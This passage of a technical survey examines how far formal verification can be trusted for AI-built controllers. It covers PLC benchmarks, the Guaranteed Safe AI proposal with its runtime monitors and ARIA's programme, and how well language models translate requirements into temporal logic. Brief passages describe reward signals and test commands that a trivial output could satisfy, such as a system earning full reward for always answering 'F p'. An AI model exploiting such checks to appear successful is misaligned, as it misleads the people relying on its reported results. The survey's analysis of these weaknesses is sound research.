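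A program succeeds if the plant reaches the required state by the deadline and in a permitted order. Kim and colleagues count safety violations separately, because a program can still finish its task after two machines have entered the same space.

Kim and colleagues tested the PLCWorld benchmark with reference programs, which succeeded in all 473 cases, and with 542 deliberately faulty programs, each of which triggered the rule it was meant to break. They also revised 18 task descriptions after four practitioners reviewed them. But they did not compare the simulated plant with measurements from physical equipment, and the simulation leaves out contact forces and deformation, so a program that makes a gripper crush the workpiece could pass. PLCWorld's results therefore depend on its own version of premise 2, that the simulated plant matches the real one.

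Six language models each wrote three programs per task, without tools or a second attempt. GPT-5.5 (April 2026 version) succeeded in 83.96 per cent of the easy cases, 84.09 per cent of the medium ones and 24.51 per cent of the hard ones. In the hard motion tasks, 65 per cent of its executed cases included a safety violation. Doubling the final deadline raised its overall success rate only from 62.65 to 63.99 per cent, so lack of time does not explain much of the poor performance on hard tasks. A likely cause is that these tasks require coordinating several jobs, but they differ in other ways too. For example, the hard motion tasks average 128 input and output signals, compared with nine in the easy ones.

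Kim and colleagues also report an "execution gap", the share of cases that end in task failure or a safety violation among programs that passed an earlier check. For GPT-5.5 it was 520 of 1,393 cases, or 37.33 per cent. The earlier check only parses the program and checks that it has the required structure, declares its inputs and outputs correctly, never writes to an input and uses supported language features. It involves neither an external compiler nor a model checker, so the execution gap is not the failure rate of formally verified programs.

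A model can also have a low gap even when the check rejects many of its programs. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a gap of 30.68 per cent, but only 82 per cent of its cases passed the check, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-5.5.

Kim and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 the four workflows from the previous section, and compared them with one of its direct runs:

| Method, all with GPT-5.5 | Success rate | Execution gap |
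|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 61.10% | 39.22% |
| LLM4PLC | 57.93% | 44.35% |
| Agents4PLC | 52.85% | 48.84% |
| AutoPLC | 63.00% | 40.69% |
| SemaPLC | 55.39% | 45.53% |

None of the workflows improved results consistently across the groups of tasks, and none of the four differences in success rate from the direct run was clearly distinguishable from chance. The original workflows might do better, since the tested versions were adaptations with limited budgets. For example, LLM4PLC ran without its human user, and Kim and colleagues had to reconstruct Agents4PLC from its paper.

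The experiment provides very little evidence about programs that passed formal verification. Of Agents4PLC's 100 final programs, only 11 passed all their formal properties, and verification timed out for 69. The 11 succeeded without a safety violation in 37 of their 40 cases. All three failures came from a single program whose formal properties contained the same mistake about a sensor as its code.

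The 14 programs recorded as violating their properties succeeded at the same rate, about 92 per cent (49 of 53 cases), also without a safety violation. The groups are small and contain different tasks, so this does not show that the checks were useless. One plausible explanation is that the checks over-approximated the plant's behaviour. They had no plant model and let the inputs take any value, so some violations may have needed sensor readings that the plant never produces. Some properties may also have been wrong.

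### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

A junction has few enough parts that an engineer can list them. Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply the same kind of argument to much more capable AI systems, in settings that include medical diagnosis and household robots. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings,
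- a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects,
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model.

The world model serves as the environment model here. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to over-approximate these effects where feasible.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, experts have audited a causal model, and at level 4, somebody has proved that the model is a faithful abstraction of physical laws. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The junction model in which anything can follow anything is a small version of level 5.

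An accurate and readable model of human behaviour may be impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues propose describing a set of things each person might do and having the verifier cover all of them, much as the junction model lets cars come and go without predicting what drivers will do.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world well enough. Parts of the world are unknown as well as complicated. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. A related proposal would require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

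Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One critic had pointed to the Perseverance mission to Mars, where engineers formally verified the lander's software but had no proof that the landing would succeed. The critic also argued that a proof about physical events would need detailed measurements of their starting conditions.

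Ammann replies that a world model has to be accurate but need not be exact. A model that states only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature, and it may not need complete measurements of the starting state. Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was hard to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no proven bound on its error, so the robot is evidence that rough models can be useful, but not that they can be proven sound.

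The reply deals well with the demand for exactness, but only partly with Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" is still a claim about the world that can be false. Designers can make such claims safer by loosening the bounds, but if they loosen them too far, no useful system will pass. At a road junction, bounds can probably be loose enough to be safe and still let a useful controller pass, because cars have limited speeds and cannot appear from nowhere. But nobody knows which bounds would be safe to assume for the effects of an unfamiliar DNA sequence on a human body.

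Dalrymple and colleagues give two further replies to the objection that the world is too complex. They first argue that AI systems able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This inference seems hasty, because a planner needs to predict only the course of events it intends to bring about, while a proof has to cover all the others as well. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit. This is an advantage over a test drive, whose assumptions are easy to overlook.

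They also show how to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that passes the check satisfies its specification for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With half-second steps and ε = one in a million, this bound is 99.3 per cent for an hour of driving and less than 0.1 per cent for a thousand hours. The vehicle may do far better, since a wrong model does not always lead to a violation, but the proof gives little assurance over a thousand hours.

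A guarantee for a short period is therefore easier to defend, and both papers combine it with a monitor. While the system runs, the monitor compares the sensor readings with what the model allows and switches to a simpler backup controller if they disagree. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety, perhaps over a couple of steps.

This helps with premise 2 if the backup has a safe option. A vehicle waiting at a junction can stay where it is, but one halfway through a turn can't make itself safe by stopping, so the guarantee has to cover the whole turn before the vehicle starts it. The monitor also depends on premise 3, because if the camera misses a car, the readings may still agree with the model.

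*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a review of research priorities with contributions from more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries. It includes world models with formal guarantees among the directions worth pursuing, but describes them as still challenging to construct. It also concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. That conclusion concerns general-purpose systems, and a controller with ten propositions and four actions is a much easier case.

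The best-known programme pursuing the idea is Safeguarded AI, at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical fields. The plan included funding a dedicated team for the machine learning. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for a phase that would have lasted from early 2026 to the end of 2027.

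ARIA cancelled that phase. In an interview on its website, ARIA (2025) explained that the newest AI models had improved so quickly that many of the required capabilities would probably arrive without a dedicated team. The programme's leadership also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been selected. The decision was a judgement about who needed to build the tools, so it is not evidence that world models are infeasible.

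The programme continues, with Ammann as director and Dalrymple as technical advisor. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the new aim as a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance, whose value is to be demonstrated in cybersecurity. ARIA is still accepting proposals and expects to fund a small number of projects. Cybersecurity is probably an easier place to start than a road or a factory, because a program's environment consists largely of other programs and of inputs in defined formats. Success there would therefore be little evidence that anyone can write a sound model of traffic.

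## How well language models write temporal logic

Premise 4 of the argument for trusting a passed check is that each formula means what its requirement means. If a language model writes the formulas, this premise depends on the model's command of temporal logic. Published scores range from 24 to 100 per cent, partly because the models differ and partly because researchers measure different abilities. Given the instruction "never turn right while a car is coming from the left", a language model may be able to do some of these things and not others:

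- write a well-formed formula, which is one that a parser accepts,
- understand a formula, for example by judging whether a given run satisfies G(car from left → ¬turn right),
- translate the sentence into an equivalent formula when somebody supplies the atomic propositions,
- ground the sentence in a particular system, by recognising that it refers to the proposition *car from left* and not to *opposite car*.

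Premise 4 requires correct translation and correct grounding. A well-formed formula can still be wrong, and a language model that interprets every operator correctly can still produce the wrong formula for a sentence.

### How a program compares two formulas

Researchers usually score a translation by comparing it with a reference formula. A program can test whether the two formulas, φ and ψ, are equivalent by converting φ ∧ ¬ψ and ψ ∧ ¬φ into Büchi automata and searching each for a reachable accepting cycle. If neither automaton has one, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise the search returns a run that satisfies one formula but not the other. A model checker performs the same search, but only over runs that the controller and environment models allow.

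For the two versions of the right-turn rule, both searches succeed, since each version accepts runs that the other rejects. The versions differ only by the outer pair of brackets, so comparing them as strings would give a misleadingly high similarity score. String matching also rejects correct answers. For "no more than one thread can have the lock", a reference might contain ¬(x₁ ∧ x₂), while a language model writes a longer but equivalent formula that lists the three permitted cases: only the first thread, only the second, or neither. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, found that 24.37 per cent of the formulas in their main experiment were equivalent to the reference, but only 18.7 per cent had exactly the same structure. An exact-match test would have rejected at least 23 per cent of the correct translations.

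The automatic comparison can take too long on large formulas. *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a study of how language models design circuits, used the program Spot to compare 57 difficult specifications with their references, and about 26 of the comparisons did not finish within 30 minutes.

The comparison also requires both formulas to use the same propositions. If the reference uses *car from left* and the translation uses *vehicle approaching*, the program treats the two as unrelated and reports a difference. Most benchmarks avoid this by giving the language model the propositions, so they do not test grounding. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which uses a logic for describing what groups of agents can bring about, has a language model judge whether the two formulas correspond. Such a judge can accept different names, but it may misread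 the sentence the same way the translator did.

### Well-formed formulas

Danso and colleagues tested seven language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash. All have since been replaced by newer models, but some rarely made grammatical mistakes. Depending on the prompt, 95 to 99 per cent of GPT-4o's formulas were well formed.

GPT-4o was much worse at recognising well-formed formulas. When Danso and colleagues gave it the grammar and asked it to classify 299 formulas, it rejected about two-thirds of the valid ones. These formulas were harder than the ones it normally writes, with deep nesting, past-time operators and made-up names. In one case a language model rejected a valid formula because it treated the proposition name *wykepokyro* as invalid. This weakness matters little in practice, since a parser can immediately check whether a formula is well-formed.

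Developers can also guarantee correct grammar. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes GraFT, a system that restricts the model at each step to symbols the grammar permits. After "G(", for example, the model can write a proposition or a negation but not an arrow. This prevents unmatched brackets like those in Yang and colleagues' appendix. It would not prevent the mistake in their right-turn rule, because the grammar permits both the mistaken rule and the correct one.

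Such help can also make small models more likely to write formulas with the right meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) combined grammar constraints with retrieved examples of similar translations, and tested models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The models that were weakest at LTL to begin with improved the most.

Language models can still make syntax errors in less common formats. In the circuit study, Gemini 3.1 Pro had three attempts to write each of 57 specifications in TLSF, a format that adds parameters and other features to LTL. About 13 of them still did not parse.

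### Translation by older models

For their main experiment, Danso and colleagues used 306 sentences from a collection based on research into people's misconceptions about LTL, and 141 from textbooks and similar sources. Each sentence came with its propositions. The experiment used three kinds of prompt:

- The minimal prompt described the task and listed the symbols.
- The detailed prompt added a grammar and the meaning of each operator.
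- The Python prompt defined each operator as a Python class, included a function that evaluates a formula on a run, and asked the language model to complete a line of code with the right formula.

The average of 24.37 per cent probably understates what these models could do. With the detailed prompt and three worked examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 235 formulas that were equivalent to the reference, 182 that were not, and 458 results that could not be compared. Danso and colleagues write that they excluded such results, but the reported score of 28 per cent is close to 235 out of all 875 (27 per cent), which suggests that they were counted. Of the 417 formulas that were compared, 56 per cent were correct. The 875 results are almost twice the number of sentences, so many of the 458 may be duplicates or processing errors. Gemini 1.5 Flash shows the same pattern. GPT-4o, which had very few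 results that could not be compared, scored between 49 and 55 per cent.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, between 61 and 64 per cent, with the Python prompt. Danso and colleagues conclude that posing the task as Python helps substantially, but they tested these two models only with that prompt, so the models themselves may account for much of the difference. Two other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, translated sentences with all three prompts. Among the formulas that the program compared, moving from the detailed prompt to Python raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 56 to 65 per cent with worked examples, and left Gemini 1.5 Flash's at about 47 per cent.

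The most common error was misplaced scope, in which an operator covers too much or too little of the formula. For example, the rule "whenever there is a car, the vehicle eventually stops" should be written G(car → F stop). If G covers only "car", the formula becomes (G car) → F stop, which requires a stop only if there is a car at every step, so a single step without a car satisfies it. Language models also sometimes wrote F where G was needed, or the reverse.

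### Too weak more often than too strong

By Danso and colleagues' own definitions, the language model's formulas seem to have been too weak more often than too strong. They interpret their results as a tendency towards over-specification, but that would normally mean formulas that are too strong. The reference entailed the model's formula in 34.45 per cent of cases, which means the formula was either equivalent to the reference or too weak. The model's formula entailed the reference in 31.51 per cent. Subtracting the equivalent formulas leaves about 10 per cent that were strictly too weak and 7 per cent that were strictly too strong. Most of the remaining formulas were either both too weak and too strong or impossible to compare.

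A difference of three points is small, but Danso and colleagues found a larger one when they tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 56 of the sentences. Without worked examples, 26 per cent of its formulas were strictly too weak and 7 per cent strictly too strong. With three examples, the figures were 17 and 13 per cent. There was no consistent tendency in either direction on 56 security requirements. Weak formulas are more dangerous than strong ones in verification, so a tendency to write them would be a problem.

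### Understanding a formula

Danso and colleagues also gave language models a formula and a run, and asked whether the run satisfied the formula. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Prompt | Satisfying runs accepted | Violating runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 56.1% | 59.0% |
| Detailed | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| Python | 78.0% | 81.3% |

The averages again cover different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in about 80 per cent of cases with the detailed prompt and about 65 per cent with the Python prompt. When it had to revise its own answer, it scored about 65 per cent with both. Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested only with the Python prompt and scored between 98 and 100 per cent. The Python prompt contains the function that evaluates formulas, so a language model can answer by working through the code.

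Most mistakes involved nested operators. Models often misjudged runs of X X X X F x₁, which requires only that x₁ be true at step 5 or later. They were reliable on formulas with a single operator, such as F x₁.

Gemini 2.5 Flash translated only 61 to 64 per cent of the sentences correctly, even though it judged nearly all the runs correctly with the same kind of prompt. Its translation errors therefore can't come mainly from not knowing the operators.

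### Translation by newer models

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic recent measurement in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They tested whether high scores on earlier benchmarks would persist for more complex formulas. They used Spot to generate random formulas and kept 897 that were satisfiable, not trivially true and different in meaning from one another. For 578 of these, they added an equivalent version in which negation applies only to single propositions.

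A program turned each of the 1,475 formulas into a stiff English sentence, using fixed phrases such as "always … holds". Three language models then each paraphrased every sentence, giving four sentences per formula and 5,900 sentence-formula pairs in total. The propositions had neutral names such as *prop_1*, so the test measured translation without grounding.

| Model | Without examples | With six examples |
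|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.69% | 68.98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.78% | 66.75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.03% | 59.44% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.31% | 53.53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.54% | 46.73% |

Accuracy fell as formulas became more complex. Bayat and colleagues measured complexity by the number of symbols in the shortest equivalent formula in the benchmark, the depth of nested temporal operators, and the size of the smallest Büchi automaton they obtained. When they estimated the effect of each measure with the others held fixed, automaton size had the largest effect. An increase of one standard deviation in automaton size multiplied the odds of a correct translation by about 0.44, which would lower a 67 per cent chance of success to about 47 per cent. The length of the English sentence had little effect, so a long list of simple conditions is probably easier to translate than a short sentence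 with a complicated order of events.

These scores are hard to apply to ordinary requirements. Random formulas are often stranger than anything an engineer would write, and the largest in the benchmark had 80 symbols. Current models may do better on simple rules. On the other hand, every sentence was derived from a formula, so it was meant to contain all the information the formula needs, while a requirement such as "stop for pedestrians" leaves some of that information out.

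Bayat and colleagues reviewed every paraphrase that all five models had translated incorrectly, and rewrote 29.3 per cent of all paraphrases, or about 1,300. This raised the average score by 9.28 percentage points without examples, from about 48 to 57 per cent, and by 10.65 points with examples. The corrections were reasonable, since a model's score should not fall because it translated a faulty sentence correctly. But the review missed any faulty paraphrase for which at least one model still produced the reference formula.

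The paraphrasing models had instructions to preserve the exact logical meaning, but the number of rewrites shows that they often failed, even though they were only rewording English.

### Which formula counts as correct

One of the six examples in Bayat and colleagues' prompt is "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold", with this translation:

prop_1 → G prop_2

The formula prop_1 → G prop_2 has no G around the whole of it, so it constrains prop_2 only if prop_1 is true at step 1. If prop_1 first becomes true at step 2, the formula holds whether or not prop_2 is ever true. Somebody who gave this instruction to a robot would probably want G(prop_1 → G prop_2).

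At least one example in an earlier benchmark, VLTL-Bench, follows the opposite convention. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives a sentence that also begins with "if" and has no word like "always", but the reference formula puts G around the whole implication. A language model that always adds G would match this reference and fail Bayat and colleagues' example.

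Conflicting conventions may explain some of the results that Bayat and colleagues obtained on the 42 distinct formulas in VLTL-Bench. GPT-5.5 translated 31 of them correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 translated 29 without examples and 32 with them. English and colleagues had reported 100 per cent accuracy for a system built on T5, a much smaller and older model fine-tuned for this kind of translation. The fine-tuned model may have done better because it had learned the conventions of such datasets, which a general model has to guess. It probably does not understand LTL better than Opus 4.7.

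A benchmark score therefore combines real errors with disagreements about what a sentence means. In practice, the right reading is the one the users intended. A missing G can be serious, because without it the right-turn rule would protect people only at the first step of the drive.

### Grounding a sentence in a particular system

VLTL-Bench tests grounding separately, in three settings: a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. One warehouse instruction is to "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage", which corresponds to the proposition *search(wine_glass)*. English and colleagues divide the work into these steps:

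1. Lifting finds the phrases that stand for propositions and replaces them with placeholders.
2. Translation turns the resulting sentence into a formula.
3. Grounding replaces each placeholder with a proposition of the system.

GPT-4.1 mini, the best model at lifting, scored 93 to 97 per cent on the new datasets for how closely its phrases overlapped with the correct ones. The system built on T5 translated every lifted sentence correctly. Grounding was much harder. In the warehouse, the best combination of model and prompt identified 34.4 per cent of the propositions and got every proposition right in only 13 per cent of the sentences. In search and rescue, GPT-4o mini got every proposition right in 68.6 per cent of the sentences.

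When English and colleagues combined the best components for all three steps, accuracy was 46.2 per cent in the warehouse, 54.4 per cent in search and rescue, and 60.1 per cent for traffic lights. The true figures may be lower, because the reported ones are almost identical to the shares of formulas that passed a test on two sample runs, one that should satisfy the formula and one that should violate it. A wrong formula can pass this test if it differs from the reference formula only on other runs.

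All the general-purpose models in this test are old, and a current one would probably recognise a "glass for alcoholic beverage" as a wine glass. A subtler problem is deciding how much of a sentence belongs in one proposition. Danso and colleagues use the sentence "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute", which should become ¬p ∧ ¬q, but several language models made it a single proposition. At the junction, the same mistake would turn "no car from the left and no pedestrian at the right" into one proposition, *road clear*, which the driving system doesn't have, so a model checker could not use the formula.

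Supplying the propositions does not always improve the result. On the 56 security requirements, withholding the propositions lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 59 to 40 per cent when it revised its own answers, and from 53 to 47 per cent when it answered once without examples. When it was given examples, withholding the propositions raised its score from 38 to 44 per cent. The percentages imply that each score is based on 32 to 36 formulas, so a few different answers could change this pattern.

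### From an instruction to a robot's controller

Bayat and colleagues tested grounding as part of a complete system for a two-wheeled robot that moves among coloured regions. The system uses synthesis, so the language model writes the formula and an algorithm computes the controller:

1. Before anyone gives an instruction, a program divides the robot's continuous range of positions and movements into a finite transition system.
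2. A language model translates the user's instruction into LTL.
3. A program translates the formula back into English, and the user confirms or rejects it.
4. Spot converts the formula into a Büchi automaton.
5. The synthesis program combines the automaton with the transition system, and looks for starting states from which the robot can satisfy the formula whatever happens.
6. If there are any, it computes a controller for the real robot from the result.

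Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48.37 per cent of the robot instructions correctly, compared with about 68 per cent of the abstract sentences. The propositions in the robot instructions were colour names, which were easy to identify, but the model also had to interpret verbs such as "reach", "visit" and "stay". GPT-5.4 mini had reworded the instructions, and Bayat and colleagues describe no hand check of the rewording. Since so many of the abstract paraphrases needed rewriting, faulty instructions may account for part of the lower score.

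Synthesis was far more reliable. The program accepts only formulas that Spot can turn into a deterministic Büchi automaton, which excludes some simple ones, such as F G blue ("from some point on, stay in the blue region"). Of the correctly translated instructions that it accepts, 97.27 per cent yielded a controller that works from at least one starting state, and every such controller satisfied its formula.

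This perfect result applies only to correct translations. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that at most about 47 per cent of the instructions would lead to a controller that does what the reference requires. The user's confirmation in step 3 is supposed to catch the rest, but Bayat and colleagues leave its effect to future work.

### Requirements from real documents

The sentences in most benchmarks come from templates, textbooks or formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) instead uses 15 requirements from seven real software documents. Six language models each translated every requirement five times, choosing their own propositions, and Newcomb and Ochoa judged all 450 formulas by hand.

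GPT-5.2 was right in 83 per cent of its attempts, Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 81 per cent and GPT-5 mini, the weakest, in 63 per cent. These scores are higher than those on the random formulas, perhaps because the requirements were simpler and the human judges accepted any reasonable reading.

Difficulty depended more on the kind of rule than on its length. All the language models succeeded every time on a long requirement about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens, because its wording follows the structure of an "until" formula. But only 5 of the 30 attempts were right for a requirement that permits manual override except during two conditions called EMCON and HERO. A typical wrong answer was

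G((automatic mode ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO) → X override permitted).

This formula requires the system to permit an override in normal conditions. During EMCON the left side is false, so the formula is satisfied whether or not the system permits an override. The prohibition is missing. One could state it as

G((EMCON ∨ HERO) → ¬override permitted).

One rule was that the person who starts a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Only 8 of 30 attempts to write it as a formula were correct, and many of the wrong formulas covered either the talker or the listeners but not both. Across all requirements, the most common fault was leaving out part of the requirement, which happened in 32 cases. In another 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the requirement was violated. Only 7 formulas added an implication that the requirement did not contain. These counts fit the evidence that language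 models more often write formulas that are too weak than too strong.

The hand judgements may be too generous. For the first requirement, GPT-5.2 wrote (f ∨ ¬a) → X e, which has no G and so applies only to the first step of a run. This is far too weak unless the requirement concerns only start-up, yet Newcomb and Ochoa counted all 30 formulas for this requirement as correct.

Even 83 per cent is low for a whole specification, because premise 4 requires every formula to be right. If each of fifteen formulas had an independent 83 per cent chance of being correct, all fifteen would be correct about 6 per cent of the time. In fact, errors cluster on certain requirements, so a specification without exceptions or contrasting roles would have better odds. At least one of GPT-5.2's five attempts was right for 14 of the 15 requirements, but generating several candidates helps only if somebody can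 recognise the correct one.

### Whether models still lack formal knowledge

Limited knowledge of formal methods is a poor explanation for the strongest recent models' translation errors, though it could plausibly explain those of older models. The best evidence comes from synthesis, where a language model must write a controller that satisfies a given LTL specification, and a model checker verifies the result.

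In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave GPT-5 one attempt at each of 433 specifications known to be realizable from an annual synthesis competition. GPT-5 solved 229, while ltlsynt, a conventional synthesis program, produced solutions for 396. Egolf and colleagues set a medium reasoning level, limited answer length and gave no feedback because they wanted to know what a language model could do alone.

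Two months later, *Natural Synthesis* reported a very different result for GPT-5.5 on the full set of 1,586 specifications. To solve an unrealizable specification, the language model had to write a strategy with which the environment defeats every controller. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 specifications on the first attempt and 1,467 after up to two rounds of counterexamples from the model checker nuXmv. The best conventional program in the 2025 competition had solved 1,297.

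The two studies differ in the reasoning level, the output language and the mix of problems, so the improvement is not due to the newer model alone. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved far fewer specifications, only 123. A pipeline that uses a fast model with little reasoning may therefore still have the old weakness.

Models that do well with LTL may not do well with less familiar formal notations. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) tested models on a small set of 43 questions about diagrams that show how components exchange messages. Gemini 3 answered 24 correctly, Qwen 3.6 Plus 21 and GPT-5.4 20. The models had particular trouble with questions about the transition systems that the diagrams describe.

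### Solving a stated problem and stating the right one

In synthesis, the specification is given and a model checker can reject every wrong answer. Proof assistants give the same kind of feedback in mathematics, as they did for Donaldson's proof in Lean. Success at these tasks shows that a language model can work with formal statements, but premise 4 requires it to choose the right statement.

Mathematicians face this problem too when they formalise a theorem. But a theorem or competition problem usually has a precise meaning already, so experts can agree on whether the formal version matches it. "Stop for pedestrians" doesn't specify how soon the vehicle must stop or for which pedestrians, and being better at logic doesn't help a model work out what the users never specified.

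An experiment in *Natural Synthesis* helps to separate the task of writing a specification from that of designing a circuit. Researchers wrote English descriptions of 57 difficult specifications. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the formal specifications, it produced correct circuits for about 38. When it was given only the English, it had to write its own specification before designing a circuit, and about 30 of its circuits satisfied the original specification. Both results, like those below, are averages over repeated runs.

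Gemini's own specifications were often doubtful. Spot proved about 9 equivalent to the original and about 9 different. The rest either did not parse or took too long to compare. Some of those that differed may be acceptable readings of an ambiguous description.

About 34 circuits passed a check against Gemini's own specification, and about 26 of these also passed against the original. *Natural Synthesis* concludes that changes of meaning are not a dominant problem, which is fair as a statement about how many circuits work. But the other eight or so, almost a quarter of the passes, matter more to somebody who relies on a passed check. Either they violate the original specification or the model checker could not verify them against it. A user who had only Gemini's specification could not have distinguished them from the other passes.

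## Specifications that are satisfied without giving protection

The specification may leave out a danger even if a language model translates every sentence correctly. The fifth of the six premises behind a passed check is that the requirements together cover what matters, and the model checker cannot test this premise. A formula in the specification can also give no protection, because it would pass whatever the controller did.

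### Vacuous satisfaction

Suppose that the designer of an environment model forgets to include cars from the left. Every controller then satisfies

G(car from left → ¬turn right),

even one that turns right at every step. The formula holds vacuously, which means that it holds only because the situation it governs never arises. NuSMV would report "true", just as it would for a careful controller. Beatty and Bryant called this problem "antecedent failure" in 1994, according to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010).

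The usual definition is broader. *LASA* (2025), which concerns security rules for computer chips, gives it as follows: a system satisfies φ vacuously if it satisfies φ and some part of φ does not affect the result. For a part that occurs only once, a single test is enough. The checker replaces the part with *true* or *false*, whichever makes φ harder to satisfy, and runs again. If the harder formula also passes, the part made no difference. The right-turn rule has two such tests:

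- Replacing "¬turn right" with *false* gives G ¬car from left. If this passes, no car ever comes from the left.
- Replacing "car from left" with *true* gives G ¬turn right. If this passes, the vehicle never turns right.

Both should fail for a vehicle that is supposed to turn right in traffic. The counterexample to G ¬car from left is then useful evidence, because it is a run in which a car comes and the vehicle does not turn in front of it.

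Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (1997), at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, described the first efficient method for detecting vacuous passes in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas*. In their experience, about 20 per cent of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model.

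Vacuous passes probably do not always indicate a problem. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every such pass as one. The driving rules suggest why, since a controller for right turns never turns left and therefore satisfies the rules about left turns vacuously, without being faulty. Someone has to decide which vacuous passes matter, and an automatic pipeline may not include a person to do this.

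An assumption can also cause vacuity. In an experiment in *FCP* (Shashank, 2026), a language model formalised the requirements for a hardware queue. Under these requirements, the component that supplies data must not add any while the queue is full. The language model treated this as an assumption about the environment, which excluded every run in which the component tried to overfill the queue. A vacuity check showed that two of the language model's formulas held vacuously.

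Some verification tools include such checks. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes an option that warns about rules that pass vacuously and assertions that are always true. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model repairs circuit designs. The pipeline accepts a repair only if the proofs succeed and the situations the engineers listed can occur. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), the commands and test suites used to decide when a software agent has finished have no equivalent safeguard. For instance, a test command that finds no tests to run may report success.

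### Checks on the formula alone

Vacuity depends on the system, but a program can find some bad formulas before any controller exists. It can test whether a formula is satisfiable and whether it is non-trivial, meaning that at least one run violates it. The formula G(stop ∧ turn left) is unsatisfiable if the vehicle can take only one action at a time, and F stop ∨ G ¬stop is trivial because every run either contains a stop or does not.

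In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) applied both checks to a translation system built on a three-billion-parameter language model. They trained and tested it on more than 200,000 pairs of requirements and formulas from thirteen fields, including aerospace and medical devices. On the test set, 86.2 per cent of its outputs were well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8 per cent were equivalent to the reference formula, so about two-thirds of the formulas that passed the checks were not equivalent to the reference.

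Quansah and Bonnah report that the checks caught 28.4 per cent of the wrong formulas, though the two overall rates imply a figure closer to 19 per cent. Among 100 missed errors that they examined, the most common type was misplaced scope, at 41 per cent. For example, the system might write (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Both formulas are satisfiable and non-trivial, as are the driving rule whose G covers only its first part and the weak pedestrian rule, G(pedestrian → F stop). Larger and newer language models translate better, but these checks would not catch such mistakes in their formulas either.

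Quansah and Bonnah also used the checks as a training signal. The system earned a reward for a formula that parsed and passed the checks, and a smaller one if the formula needed repair. The reward helped, since without it only 18.2 per cent of the formulas were equivalent to the reference. But the reward does not depend on the requirement, so a system that answered every request with "F p" would earn the maximum. Earlier training on correct pairs presumably kept the system from doing this.

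A formula can also pass a check against known safety rules without giving protection. In *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) translate driving instructions into LTL and test whether each formula entails a set of safety rules. If a formula fails, language models revise it and the test runs again. The researchers report a violation rate of zero. But an unsatisfiable formula entails every rule, so the test alone would accept a formula that no vehicle could obey.

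Their main example has a similar weakness. The instruction begins by telling the driver to go straight for 200 metres. After three rounds of revision, the formula for this part is

G(start → (F straight 200 m ∨ G ¬straight 200 m)).

The part in brackets is trivial, so the clause allows every run, including those in which the vehicle never goes straight, although Li and colleagues describe it as a restriction. As printed, their final formula also does not entail one of the two safety rules, because it contains neither of that rule's propositions.

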